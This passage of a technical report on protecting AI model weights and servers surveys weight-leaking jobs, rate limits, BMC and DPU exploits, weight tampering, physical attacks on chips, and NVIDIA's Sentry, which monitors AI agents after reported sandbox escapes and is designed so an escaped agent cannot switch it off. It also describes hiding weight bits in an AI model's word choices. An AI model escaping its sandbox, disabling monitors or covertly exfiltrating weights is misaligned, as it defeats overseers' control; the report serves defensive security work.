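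Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if confidential computing appears to add little overhead. Their paired comparisons are a good safeguard against bias, but they cover one server and exclude the time needed for attestation and for starting the virtual machine.

### Jobs that leak the weights

Encryption can't protect the weights from the job that uses them. Suppose a training job includes a poisoned software package that copies the weights into the results file. The accelerator encrypts the file and delivers it to the authorised recipient, and every check passes, but an attacker who can read the results now has the weights.

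Once a compute engine has accessed the GPU's protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside it, so such a job can't write unencrypted weights straight into the host's memory. The weights have to leave through a copy engine, which encrypts them for the customer's virtual machine. The encryption protects them from the cloud provider, but not from malicious code in the customer's software.

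If an attacker sends weights out through the model's output, the management processor can't stop the leak by inspecting that output. It would have to distinguish the model's genuine answers from weights disguised as text, and a careful attacker could hide a few bits of the weights in each answer through the choice of words.

A compromised host may also be able to steal weights without any malicious program, by combining operations that are harmless individually. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. Matrix multiplication is a simple example. A model's layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and a host that can choose the input can use the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix unchanged:

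$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&7\\2&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&7\\2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The output is the secret weights. If copying results to the host is also a permitted operation, the host can collect the whole model one layer at a time. Checking signatures doesn't prevent this, because the laboratory has signed both the operation that produces the output and the one that copies it.

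The attack depends on running a layer separately. In a normal run, each layer's output goes directly into the next, and only the final answer leaves the chip. The SL5 draft therefore requires laboratories to prevent a compromised host from combining approved operations into a leak. Thiergart and colleagues say current commercial accelerators have no mechanism for this. Ascend-CC's check on the order of a job's programs is one possible defence.

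### Approving a whole job at once

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) places hardware in front of an unmodified accelerator to check whole jobs. The prototype's accelerator multiplies matrices on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Software normally sets up a job by writing 12 values to the accelerator's registers, including the addresses of the input, weights and output, and the matrix sizes. The last write starts the job.

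In WADJET, the software can't write to those registers. A hardware gate is the only route to them, and it works as follows:

1. A separate computer, the authority, decides which jobs to allow. It encrypts the complete list of 12 writes together with a sequence number, and adds a tag. The host doesn't have the key.
2. The host passes this sealed job to the gate.
3. The gate decrypts the job into a private buffer, then checks the tag and confirms that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before.
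4. It stores the new sequence number and only then writes the 12 values to the accelerator.

The gate stores the number first so that nobody can submit a job again after it fails halfway.

Checking each write separately would be simpler than checking whole jobs, but much weaker. El-Hadedy tested this in a software model with 1,000 pairs of approved jobs. For each pair, the host sent the first few writes of one job and then the remaining writes of the other, switching at each of the 11 possible points. With a tag on every write, 8,000 of the 11,000 mixed jobs started in a configuration that nobody had approved. The other 3,000 were identical to an approved job. A strict counter on the writes prevented the mixed jobs from starting, but some of their values had already reached the registers. When the gate checked whole jobs, none of those values reached the registers.

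El-Hadedy then ran a small language model on the FPGA. One pass through the model took 210 jobs. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. It added about 10 microseconds to each job, or roughly 0.5% to 1.4% of the job's running time. A formal proof of the gate's design also covers cases that the hardware tests didn't, such as the host writing to the gate while it is busy.

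WADJET wouldn't prevent the identity-matrix attack by itself. The gate fixes the addresses the accelerator reads from, but not the data stored there. In the prototype, the host places both the inputs and the weights in memory, so it can already read the weights. An accelerator that had to keep the weights secret would also need to encrypt memory transfers and treat a full pass through the model as one job, because the host can see the results of each of the 210 smaller jobs.

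The design also relies on the host being unable to reset or reconfigure the FPGA, since a reset clears the stored sequence number and the key. The authority must also judge correctly which jobs are safe. If it approves a training job with a poisoned package, the gate will release the job.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

In case these protections fail, the SL5 draft requires the most sensitive models to be kept in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building or site, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. A model's weights are usually far larger than the answers it gives, so the limit can let answers through while slowing the theft of weights, even if nobody notices the theft.

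If the stolen data has size $S$ and the limit is $r$, the theft takes at least

$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

Under a limit of 1 megabyte per second, transferring 1 TB ($10^{12}$ bytes) takes $10^6$ seconds, or 11.6 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, it takes $10^8$ seconds, or about 3.2 years.

A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights. Asad and Grunseid ran some of their models in a format with about 4 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16. A model stored this way may work slightly less well, but it takes up only a quarter of the space:

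| Outbound limit | 1 TB of weights | Same model at a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 29 days |
| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | 9.5 months |

If several enclaves hold the same model, a thief who has compromised all of them can take a different part from each. Ten enclaves, each limited to 10 kB/s, would together leak a 1 TB model in 116 days. A laboratory should therefore set one combined limit for all copies of a model, based on the size of the model's smallest useful version.

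Thiergart and colleagues list the threshold as an open question. It depends on how much legitimate output the laboratory needs. At roughly four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), a limit of 10 kB/s allows about 2,500 tokens per second. This would be enough for about 50 people or programs each receiving 50 tokens per second, but not for a public chatbot with millions of users. The SL5 draft is mainly for laboratories that use their best models internally for research, where a limit this low is more realistic.

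The draft also suggests ways to send less out of the enclave. The laboratory can remove the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves, or combine many results into a summary. The most capable model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside would run.

Training is harder to fit within the limit. The draft prohibits direct network connections between enclaves, so a laboratory that trains one model at several sites would have to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging updates this way once a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

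The limit must apply to every connection out of the enclave, including the network that administrators use to manage the servers. The limit does not stop an attacker from altering the weights, for example through a compromised DPU.

### A module that only runs the model

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them. Users could send it inputs and receive outputs, but it would have no command for reading the weights. The idea came eighth for importance in a ranking based on the views of more than 20 AI and security leaders and experts.

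The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or driver, and its chip would support only the few operations needed to run a transformer, the usual design for language models. The weights would have their own memory, which the owner could write only once. Inputs, intermediate results and outputs would have a separate memory, and fixed circuits between the two would prevent weights from being copied into it. An independent monitor would stop the chip if the chip did anything unexpected.

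This would remove most of the ways in which an authorised job can leak weights. An attacker would have no general-purpose program to poison, and a host that can send only text can't feed the identity matrix to a single layer. The simpler chip might also be small enough for engineers to prove mathematically that the weights can affect the output only through the model's own calculations, which would be impractical for an ordinary GPU.

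The laboratory would give up most of a GPU's flexibility. A module built only to run models couldn't train or fine-tune them, and researchers couldn't use it to study a model's inner workings. These tasks need direct access to the weights, so the laboratory would still need ordinary accelerators for them and would have to protect those too. A new type of model might need a new chip. Debugging would also be harder, because a detailed error report could reveal weights.

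Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%, but nobody has built a module that could test this. They expect a production version to be several years away. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, so they have more of a commercial interest in their recommendations on testing and audits than in this one.

Even a perfect module would leave distillation possible, in which an attacker asks a model many questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. The module could make this harder by returning only the most likely words instead of a probability for every word, by adding a little random noise, or by refusing suspicious series of questions. Each of these measures also makes the model less useful to honest customers, and Gekker and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for many uses. Limiting outbound data doesn't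 solve it either, because at 10 kB/s a model can still send out about 315 GB of text a year, or nearly 80 billion tokens, which is probably plenty for training a smaller imitation.

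## Securing the server's management controller and network processor

An attacker could reach a model through the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) or its data processing unit (DPU), if it has one, instead of through the host or a poisoned job. The BMC and DPU have deep access to the machine and run far more code than a root of trust such as Caliptra.

### Isolated processors with large attack surfaces

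Isolation and hardening are different properties. A processor is isolated if software on the host can't read its memory or change its code. It is hardened if it runs little code, accepts few kinds of request and has defences that make bugs difficult to exploit. BMCs and DPUs are isolated from the host, but a processor with this much software and this many connections is hard to harden:

| | BMC | DPU |
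|---|---|---|
| Typical software | Linux, with user accounts, a web server and a remote console | Linux, with networking, storage and security services |
| Connections | Management network | Management network and the server's data traffic |
| Access to the server | Power, boot settings and stored firmware | Network traffic and, through DMA, host memory |

NVIDIA promotes its BlueField DPUs as keeping security services in a domain separate from the host. This separation helps protect those services from an attacker on the host. But it also protects an attacker who enters the DPU from the network, because security software on the host can't inspect the DPU or remove anything the attacker has installed there.

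Adding a management processor can make a server less secure. If the BMC is easier to break into than the host, an attacker will start with the BMC and use it to take over the host. Large operators also tend to run the same BMC firmware on many servers, so one flaw can expose all of them.

### A login flaw in widely used BMC firmware

Many server makers build their BMCs around AMI's MegaRAC SPx firmware. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that lets a remote attacker bypass MegaRAC's login. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* (2026), the flaw is in the Redfish Host Interface. Redfish is a standard web interface for managing servers, and its host interface is meant for software on the server itself.

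The attacker needs a network connection to the BMC but no user name or password. Once in, the attacker can do much of what an administrator can, such as restarting the server or changing how it boots. Secure boot doesn't prevent this, because the flawed firmware is genuine and correctly signed.

CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025, reportedly the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of real attacks, so readers don't have to rely on a vendor's claim that this one is dangerous. That matters because the Cyber Security News article reporting the listing also promotes Eclypsium's products. The listing doesn't show that anyone used the flaw against AI servers.

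The fix is a corrected version of MegaRAC, which, like AMI's network-boot fix, has to reach owners through their server makers. Until it arrives, owners can keep attackers away from the BMC by putting it on a separate network. They will need that network for later flaws too. HD Moore, a veteran security researcher, disclosed several more BMC vulnerabilities in the summer of 2026, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News.

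Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* claims that an attacker could exploit BMC flaws to install a lasting backdoor in the BMC firmware of NVIDIA's DGX servers, and then control the models running on them. On a DGX H100, the external root-of-trust chip should reject an altered BMC image at the next restart. The attacker would therefore also have to bypass that chip or break in again after each restart.

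### From the BMC to the host's boot settings

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's offensive security team examined AMI firmware that is common in data centres. The team had no source code, so it reverse-engineered a firmware image. It found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine.

| Access the team started with | Result |
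|---|---|
| Network connection to the BMC | Valid user names, and password hashes to attack offline |
| Network connection to the BMC's login | Its own code running on the BMC |
| A BMC account | All user names and passwords, sensitive files, and access to the memory of a BMC program |
| Full control of the BMC | A command line on the host, and the host's Secure Boot switched off |

The BMC leaked user names through timing. It compared the name it received with the stored name one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, so a guess that began correctly took slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can confirm each letter separately needs at most $26 \times 8 = 208$ guesses to find an eight-letter name, instead of up to $26^8$, or about 209 billion. A comparison that always takes the same time removes the leak.

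With a valid username, the team could request a hash of that user's password and test guesses against it on another computer. Researchers had identified this weakness in IPMI, an older management standard, in 2013.

The BMC's login code also copied input into a fixed-size area of memory without checking its length. On a modern PC, several standard defences would make such a bug difficult to exploit. For example, the operating system loads programs at unpredictable addresses and blocks code from running in memory meant for data. The BMC firmware was isolated from the host but had none of these defences, and NVIDIA's team reported that the exploit wasn't difficult to write.

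The team then used the BMC to take over the host in two ways. It opened the BMC's remote keyboard and screen, changed the host's boot options and got a command line without needing a password. Secure Boot was off on that server. If it had been on, the team could have used the BMC to turn it off in the settings menu, unless the owner had set a password for the menu.

The other route probably bypasses that password too, because the BMC could write to the flash chip that stores the host's start-up firmware and settings without going through the menu. The team confirmed that this method could switch off Secure Boot.

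A signature check on the host's firmware may not catch such a change, because the vendor can't sign settings that owners are allowed to edit. Measured boot is more useful here, since the record that a remote customer checks normally includes whether Secure Boot is on.

An attacker with write access to the host's flash could threaten even customers who use a TEE. On a server where nothing else checks the flash, a remote attacker who hijacks the BMC could install the altered start-up firmware that the Fabricked attack on AMD's CPUs needs.

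AMI patched the flaws and coordinated the updates with its customers. NVIDIA issued its own vulnerability numbers without waiting for AMI's, so that owners of affected NVIDIA systems could act sooner.

### Changing a model's answers through the DPU

In *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland announced on 29 October 2026 a demonstration by Eclypsium, in partnership with NVIDIA, of how compromised infrastructure can affect a model's reasoning. CNN reported two examples. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights, and the model then gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

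The attacker needs access to a network that reaches either the DPU or the BMC. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory. The attack takes less than a minute, and the user sees nothing unusual.

A small change in the weights can have a large effect on an answer. Suppose a model chooses between two replies, "go to hospital" with a score of $z_1$ and "stay at home" with a score of $z_2$. The probability of the first is

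$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

With scores of 4 and 1, the model recommends the hospital 95% of the time. If an attacker alters the weights to raise the second score to 6, that rate falls to 12%. The model still writes fluent text and may answer every other question as before.

Secure boot can't detect this attack because the attacker hasn't changed any firmware. Hashing the weights on disk doesn't help either, since the attacker has changed only the copy in memory. An operator could periodically hash the weights in memory, or ask the model a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with earlier ones. The questions would catch a targeted change only if one of them covered the affected subject.

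The attack works only if certain security settings are off. CNN doesn't name them, but they are probably the ones that restrict DMA, such as the IOMMU settings. An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, an independent hardware security researcher who reviewed the findings for CNN, called the attacks fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks.

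The spokesperson also called the scenarios "hypothetical" and said they contained nothing new to the industry. The technique may well be old, but its use against a model's weights shows what an operator risks by leaving the protections off. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist and says their effectiveness depends on how operators configure them. We don't know how many AI servers run without the protections, but Lin and colleagues say the IOMMU is commonly off by default on Ubuntu, which suggests that the number isn't small.

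A hijacked BMC might also be able to turn the protections off. The setting that enables the IOMMU is usually among the host's start-up settings, and NVIDIA's team showed that a BMC can rewrite some of those. An attacker could then use the BMC to disable the IOMMU and the DPU to change the weights.

Eclypsium, which also disclosed the MegaRAC flaw, has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells monitoring for GPUs, AI servers and BMCs. In December 2025 it announced that it had joined Inception, NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). But CNN's two outside experts found the demonstration credible, and NVIDIA disputed that it was new but did not dispute that it works.

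In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a talk at the 2026 CanSecWest security conference, Lyakhov and Michael showed how they bypassed secure boot on the BlueField-3, the DPU that NVIDIA lists for the DGX H100. They used the bypass to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, which is malicious code that loads before the operating system. They then attacked the host's memory from the DPU through DMA.

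A bootkit lets an attacker keep access after restarts, and owners can't rely on the DPU's own operating system to detect the intruder. The talk's abstract doesn't specify a fix or the access an attacker needs, so owners should ask NVIDIA which BlueField-3 firmware fixes the flaw, and whether the flaw is in code that an update can change. Lyakhov works for Eclypsium, so the talk isn't independent confirmation of the October demonstration.

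### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

NVIDIA expanded the role of DPUs while researchers were finding ways to attack them. On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) introduced the Open Agent Safety Platform, citing several laboratories' reports that AI agents had broken out of their test environments. The platform's two main parts are OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox on the server's CPU and controls which files, networks and programs the agent can use. Sentry monitors the agent from a BlueField-4 DPU.

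An agent that escapes from its sandbox could switch off a monitor on the same CPU, but it would have to break into a separate computer to stop Sentry. NVIDIA (2026), in *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, lists the work that this design moves to the DPU:

- Controlling the agent's only route to the model. A gateway called DOCA Tower decrypts the traffic and checks each request against the operator's rules.
- Inspecting the agent's environment. A tool called DOCA Argus reads the memory of the container or small virtual machine in which the agent runs, so Sentry can check, for example, that the container's hash is on an approved list.
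- Looking for unusual behaviour with specialised AI models that classify the agent's messages.
- Cutting off an agent that breaks the rules, which NVIDIA says takes milliseconds.
- Keeping signed, tamper-evident records of what the agent did.

These functions make the DPU a more valuable target. The gateway decrypts the traffic, so an attacker who took over the gateway could read every question and rewrite every answer without finding the weights in memory. Memory inspection also requires some of the access that the Eclypsium attack misuses.

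An operator may be able to manage the conflict over memory access with an IOMMU, which can let a device read a page without letting it write there. The operator could give the DPU read-only access to the agent's memory and no access to the rest, so the DPU could inspect the agent but not change a model's weights. A buyer should ask NVIDIA whether Sentry works under these limits. Sentry may also be hard to combine with a confidential virtual machine, because the virtual machine could block the memory inspection.

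Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") notes that one company supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. A mistake in a component they share could therefore affect both. Hardwareluxx also considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) adds that Sentry needs supported hardware. NVIDIA describes it running on the BlueField-4, so it may not be available on servers with the BlueField-3.

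Sentry is probably worthwhile for an operator whose main worry is a rogue agent. An operator who mainly fears a state breaking in through the management network should harden the DPU before giving it these powers.

### Hardening the BMC and the DPU

The first step below blocks the most attackers and doesn't depend on a vendor's patch. Each step needs a test, because a disabled or misconfigured protection can look the same as a working one.

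1. Put the BMCs and the DPUs' management ports on a separate network. Neither the internet nor customers' jobs should be able to reach it, and administrators should enter through a single, closely monitored machine. The network should also block traffic between BMCs, so that one hijacked controller can't attack the others. The host may have its own connection to the BMC inside the server, which a separate network doesn't cover, so the operator should disable that connection if nothing needs it. The step has failed if a BMC answers a connection from the internet, from a customer's virtual machine or from another BMC.

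2. Remove default credentials. Every controller needs its own long, random password, and the operator should switch off any setting that allows access without a login. Password length matters because of the hash leak that NVIDIA's team used. At 10 billion guesses per second, an attacker can try every eight-letter lower-case password in 21 seconds, but sixteen random letters and digits would take about 150 billion years. Turning off IPMI over the network, where Redfish can replace it, also closes the leak. The step has failed if a factory password works on any machine, if one password opens two machines, or if a request without a login returns anything useful.

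3. Verify the controllers' firmware. The BMC and the DPU should each start only signed firmware above a minimum version, and report its hash to a verifier outside the server. NVIDIA's firmware guide for the DGX B200, for example, covers two flaws in the program that starts the BMC's operating system and supplies a patched version. An altered or outdated image that starts is a clear failure. So is a hash that doesn't match the vendor's published value, or a controller that stops reporting. Since a bootkit might falsify reports that the DPU's own software produces, the measurement should come from hardware that starts before that software.

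4. Limit the DPU's access to memory. The operator should switch on the IOMMU and give the DPU only the buffers it needs for network and storage traffic. In some configurations, the IOMMU is on but lets a device reach everything, so checking that it is on isn't enough. To test it, the operator can put a known pattern in host memory outside those buffers and try to read and overwrite it from the DPU. If either attempt succeeds, the limit has failed. The operator should repeat the test while the server is starting, before the host's operating system has set up its own limits, and should test the accelerator's memory too. Network cards often exchange data directly with GPUs to speed up training, and that traffic may not pass through the IOMMU.

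5. Make the accelerator refuse unsigned requests from the BMC. A computer outside the server should sign every request that could weaken a protection, such as opening a debug port, and the BMC should only pass it on. The signature must cover the accelerator's identity and a fresh random number, or a hijacked BMC could replay an old request or send it to another chip. The BMC can still read temperatures and lower the power limit without a signature, because it may have to act quickly when a server overheats. The step has failed if the accelerator carries out an unsigned, replayed or misdirected request.

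6. Keep the logs elsewhere. An intruder with full control of a BMC can delete its records, so the BMC should send each entry to another machine as soon as it writes it. The entries should cover logins, firmware updates and changes to boot settings. Numbering them makes a deletion visible. If entry 412 follows entry 409, two are missing. The operator should treat silence as an alarm as well, and can test this by disconnecting a controller and timing how long it takes for somebody to notice.

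Operators often fail to restrict access to their servers' monitoring data. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that scans by the security company Lava between March and May 2026 found more than 2,000 servers publishing data from an NVIDIA monitoring tool on the internet without requiring a login. The servers contained over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million, and belonged to nearly 300 organisations.

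This tool runs on the host, not the BMC, so the figures don't measure how many BMCs are exposed. They do show how often an interface intended for administrators ends up open to everyone. A related tool revealed some servers' BIOS details, which could help an attacker who needs to know the exact firmware build, as in the network-boot attack on EDK II.

Lava also found that an attacker could crash the NVIDIA tool by sending it many requests at once, which would leave the operator unable to see the GPUs' health. An operator with an alarm for missing data would notice the crash. Help Net Security reports that Lava first blamed the operators' configuration, then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's official, unmodified software. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 and published a security bulletin in July 2026.

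Operators who expect attacks by states can also send the logs through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. An intruder on the BMC could then add false entries but couldn't erase the true ones. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) includes data diodes and strict partitions in its design for facilities that run models under such threats. RAND says operators can build these facilities with existing technology, but it recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response because they need fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access.

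If any of these tests fails on a machine in use, or the logs show an intrusion, the operator shouldn't rely on the affected controller to update its own firmware, because an intruder could fake a successful update. A separate root of trust or a technician should rewrite the firmware instead. The operator then has to replace every password and key the controller held, check the host's boot settings, and attest the accelerators again. The operator should then reload the weights from a verified encrypted copy, because the copy in memory may have been altered.

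## Resisting physical attack and tampering in the factory

Someone with physical access to a server can attack it without breaking into its BMC or DPU. A technician can attach equipment to the board, and a factory worker can tamper with an accelerator before it is sold.

### Four ways to attack a chip

The table lists attacks roughly from easiest to hardest. The prices in the first two rows come from published attacks on server CPUs. The last two rows are only approximate because the effort varies a lot between chips.

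| Attack | Equipment | Time | Damage to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a link on the board | An interposer, under $1,000 | Long enough to fit it and record the traffic | None |
| Disturbing the voltage or clock | A microcontroller and a flash programmer, about $42 | A few hours to prepare, then often under an hour | Usually none, but many crashes |
| Measuring power use or radiation | A probe and a fast recorder | Hours to weeks | None |
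| Opening the package | A specialist laboratory | Weeks or more | Often destroys it |

NVIDIA's threat model for the H100 covers attackers who tap the link to the CPU or unplug the card, but not what Gu and colleagues call "sophisticated physical attacks", such as opening the package. Modern GPUs have dense wiring under several protective layers, so trying to open the package is likely to ruin the chip. It is unclear whether the threat model also excludes attacks that disturb the voltage with a $42 kit, so a buyer would need to ask.

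The CPU makers exclude more physical attacks from their protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) puts physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP, AMD's trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel (2025) takes the same position on taps of the memory bus, the wires between a CPU and its memory. An H100 needs a TEE from one of these companies. The combined system is therefore meant to protect the model from a tap on the link to the GPU but not from a tap on the CPU's memory, although the model passes through both.

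ITX's threat model also excludes power measurements, which Vaswani and colleagues argue reveal little about a typical AI job. That may well be true of the weights, which are huge. But a signing key is only a few hundred bits long, so a small leak each time the chip uses the key could be enough to recover it.

### The 2021 attack on AMD's security processor

Voltage glitching means lowering a chip's supply voltage for an instant so that it makes a mistake, such as accepting something it should reject. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) used it against the security processor in AMD's EPYC CPUs. The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, every generation that supported SEV at the time.

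The security processor's boot code reads a public key from flash memory and compares the key's hash with one stored in the chip. The researchers substituted their own key and disturbed the voltage during the comparison. Most attempts failed, but their equipment restarted the machine automatically and could make about 1,100 attempts an hour. Once they tuned it to a particular CPU, a success took between 13.5 minutes (Zen 1) and 46.5 minutes (Zen 3) on average. The microcontroller they used was small enough to leave inside an ordinary server.

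After a successful attack, the processor ran any firmware the researchers had signed. On a Zen 2 machine with the latest SEV firmware, they installed a version that ignored the customer's ban on debugging, which let the host decrypt a virtual machine's memory. Attestation would still have succeeded, because the report measured the virtual machine and not the altered SEV firmware.

They also extracted the secret behind the permanent signing key on all three generations and, on Zen 3, the seed of the newer, version-dependent key. AMD's chain of hashes is supposed to give each firmware version only its own value and those of older versions. But a forged image can carry any version number, so the researchers set theirs to 255, the highest. The boot code then gave them the value at the top of the chain, from which they could compute the key for every version.

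As in the 2019 attack, one extracted key threatens customers on machines that the attacker has never touched, although SEV-SNP handles migration differently. Suppose a dishonest administrator at a cloud provider buys an EPYC CPU and extracts its key at home, while a customer's virtual machine runs on one of the provider's intact servers. SEV-SNP lets a helper program called a migration agent move the virtual machine to another server, and the agent receives the key to the exported memory. The administrator uses the stolen CPU key to sign a report vouching for a malicious agent. Because the signature is valid and traces back to AMD, the customer accepts the agent, and the administrator can then decrypt the virtual machine's memory.

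Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that customers could no longer rely on SEV's remote attestation on any of the three generations. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement. Shen and Qin have since recovered the same seed on Zen 3 with software alone, so physical access is no longer necessary for that generation.

### Taps on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that put an interposer between a server's memory modules and their slots. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, disclosed that October by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended the WireTap approach to DDR5, which current servers use.

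A CPU with a TEE encrypts what it writes to memory, so the interposer sees only ciphertext. The weakness, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, is that the encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext depends only on the key $K$, the address $a$ and the data $P$:

$$C = E_K(a, P)$$

If the CPU writes the same data to the same address twice, the interposer records the same ciphertext twice. Suppose a program stores a secret key one bit at a time at a fixed address, so that only two ciphertexts appear there. An attacker who works out which ciphertext means 1 can then read every later bit. TEE.fail extracts secrets from memory traffic in this way. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses point to the same memory location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the CPU doesn't guard.

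The TEE.fail interposer used off-the-shelf parts. According to The Hacker News (2025), it extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that would have passed Intel's or AMD's trust checks. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature didn't prevent this because it stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, whereas the interposer reads the data directly from the wires.

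To stop these attacks, the encryption could also depend on a counter, $n$, that changes with every write:

$$C = E_K(a, n, P)$$

Encrypting each block of memory with a changing counter would make repeated data look different each time, but the CPU would have to store and protect every counter, which takes space and slows each access. Intel's SGX for consumer PCs had a defence of this kind, and Intel discontinued it partly because of its effect on performance. A fix needs new circuits in the CPU, and *TEE Anchor* considers waiting for them unrealistic as of 2026. AMD says it plans no mitigation. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the affected DDR5 platforms.

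The stolen keys also affect GPUs. On Blackwell, according to Asad and Grunseid, a customer checks a TDX report together with the GPU's own report. An attacker with an Intel attestation key can forge the TDX report on a machine that has no TEE. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press article that circulates as a repost, NVIDIA's GPU report isn't tied to a particular virtual machine, so the attacker can borrow a valid one from another GPU. Both reports then pass, but the customer's job runs unprotected. The article names the H100, H200, B100 and B200.

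If NVIDIA tied each report to one virtual machine, no virtual machine could use another one's report. But an attacker with the CPU's key could still set up a fake virtual machine, connect it to a genuine GPU and keep the GPU's session keys.

The H100's own memory is inside the GPU's package, so it has no slots for an interposer. This helps protect the weights, which are unencrypted there.

### Moving the root of trust onto the die

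Because ITX puts its root of trust, the CCU, on a separate chip from the IPU, an attacker can target the links between them. Vaswani and colleagues concede that somebody who taps the links between the CCU, the power microcontroller and the IPU could copy the keys on their way to the IPU and decrypt everything that crosses the encrypted PCIe link. The attacker could also falsify the hash of the microcontroller's firmware before the CCU records it.

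If the root of trust were on the IPU's die, an attacker would have to open the package to reach those wires. The IPU already keeps its working data in about 900 megabytes of on-chip memory, so it has no memory bus to tap. But holding 1 terabyte of model weights at once would take more than 1,000 IPUs, and the prototype doesn't encrypt the links between them.

Putting a management processor on the die does little to protect it from glitching. AMD's security processor shares a package with the CPU's cores, but it takes its power from a regulator on the motherboard, which the 2021 attack exploited. A chip needs separate defences against each kind of attack.

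### Creating the device secret in an untrusted factory

Anybody in the factory who copied the device secret behind ITX's keys could impersonate the chip for as long as it was in use. Vaswani and colleagues assume that the factory may be hostile, and describe how a production version could create the secret there anyway:

1. Graphcore encrypts the CCU's firmware. It gives the board maker the decryption key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. The module checks each CCU's certificate and encrypts the firmware key so that only that CCU can read it.
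2. The CCU installs the firmware and reserves a region of memory that only its permanent bootloader can use. Debug access should also close at this stage, before there is a secret to read.
3. At the first start, the bootloader generates the device secret with the chip's random number generator and stores it in the reserved region. The secret never leaves the chip.
4. The factory's tester collects certificate signing requests, which contain the chip's public keys and ask Graphcore to certify them. It also sends the chip a fresh random number, and the bootloader returns this number in a signed statement about itself.
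5. Graphcore checks the requests, the signature and the random number, and only then issues the certificates.

The signed statement is needed because a dishonest factory could install CCUs that contain its own firmware. Their certificate requests would look normal, since anybody can generate a key pair and write a valid request. Graphcore therefore hides a secret in the bootloader of each production batch, and a chip needs that secret to sign the statement. The random number prevents the factory from reusing a genuine chip's response.

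However, all the chips in a batch share this bootloader secret. If a factory worker extracted it from one chip, perhaps by glitching, every counterfeit in that batch could pass. Graphcore would limit the damage by setting the batch's certificate to expire on the batch's production date.

A buyer of H100s should ask whether each chip generates its own identity key or a machine at the factory writes one into the chip's fuses. If the factory writes the key, the buyer also has to trust that nobody kept a copy.

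### What the buyer still has to trust

Generating the secret on the chip removes the board maker from the trusted computing base, but several other parties remain in it. For ITX, these include the designers at Graphcore and at STMicroelectronics, which makes the CCU. They also include Graphcore's certificate authority, which could certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist, and whoever publishes the list of good firmware, who could add a bad version.

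Vaswani and colleagues assume that attackers control manufacturing after the finished design goes to the foundry. But none of the five steps examines the circuits, so the buyer also has to trust the masks, the stencils that a foundry uses to print a design onto silicon. A small change to the random number generator would be enough to let an attacker find a chip's secret. If the altered generator produced only $2^{32}$ different secrets, or about 4.3 billion, they would all still look random. An attacker who knew about the change could derive the public key from each possible secret and compare it with the one in the chip's certificate. At a million guesses per second, this would take at most 72 minutes.

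### Defences and what they cost

Boot code can repeat its important checks, so that a single glitch isn't enough. Suppose a glitch defeats one check in 500 attempts, close to the best rate in the 2021 study. At 1,100 attempts an hour, an attacker needs about 27 minutes on average. If the attacker must defeat two independent checks in the same start, the chance falls to

$$\left(\frac{1}{500}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{250{,}000}$$

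and the average wait rises to about nine and a half days. The second check adds almost nothing to the start-up time. Its main cost is more permanent code, which nobody can patch. The checks may also not be independent, because an attacker who learns their timing can disturb both. Random delays between them make this harder.

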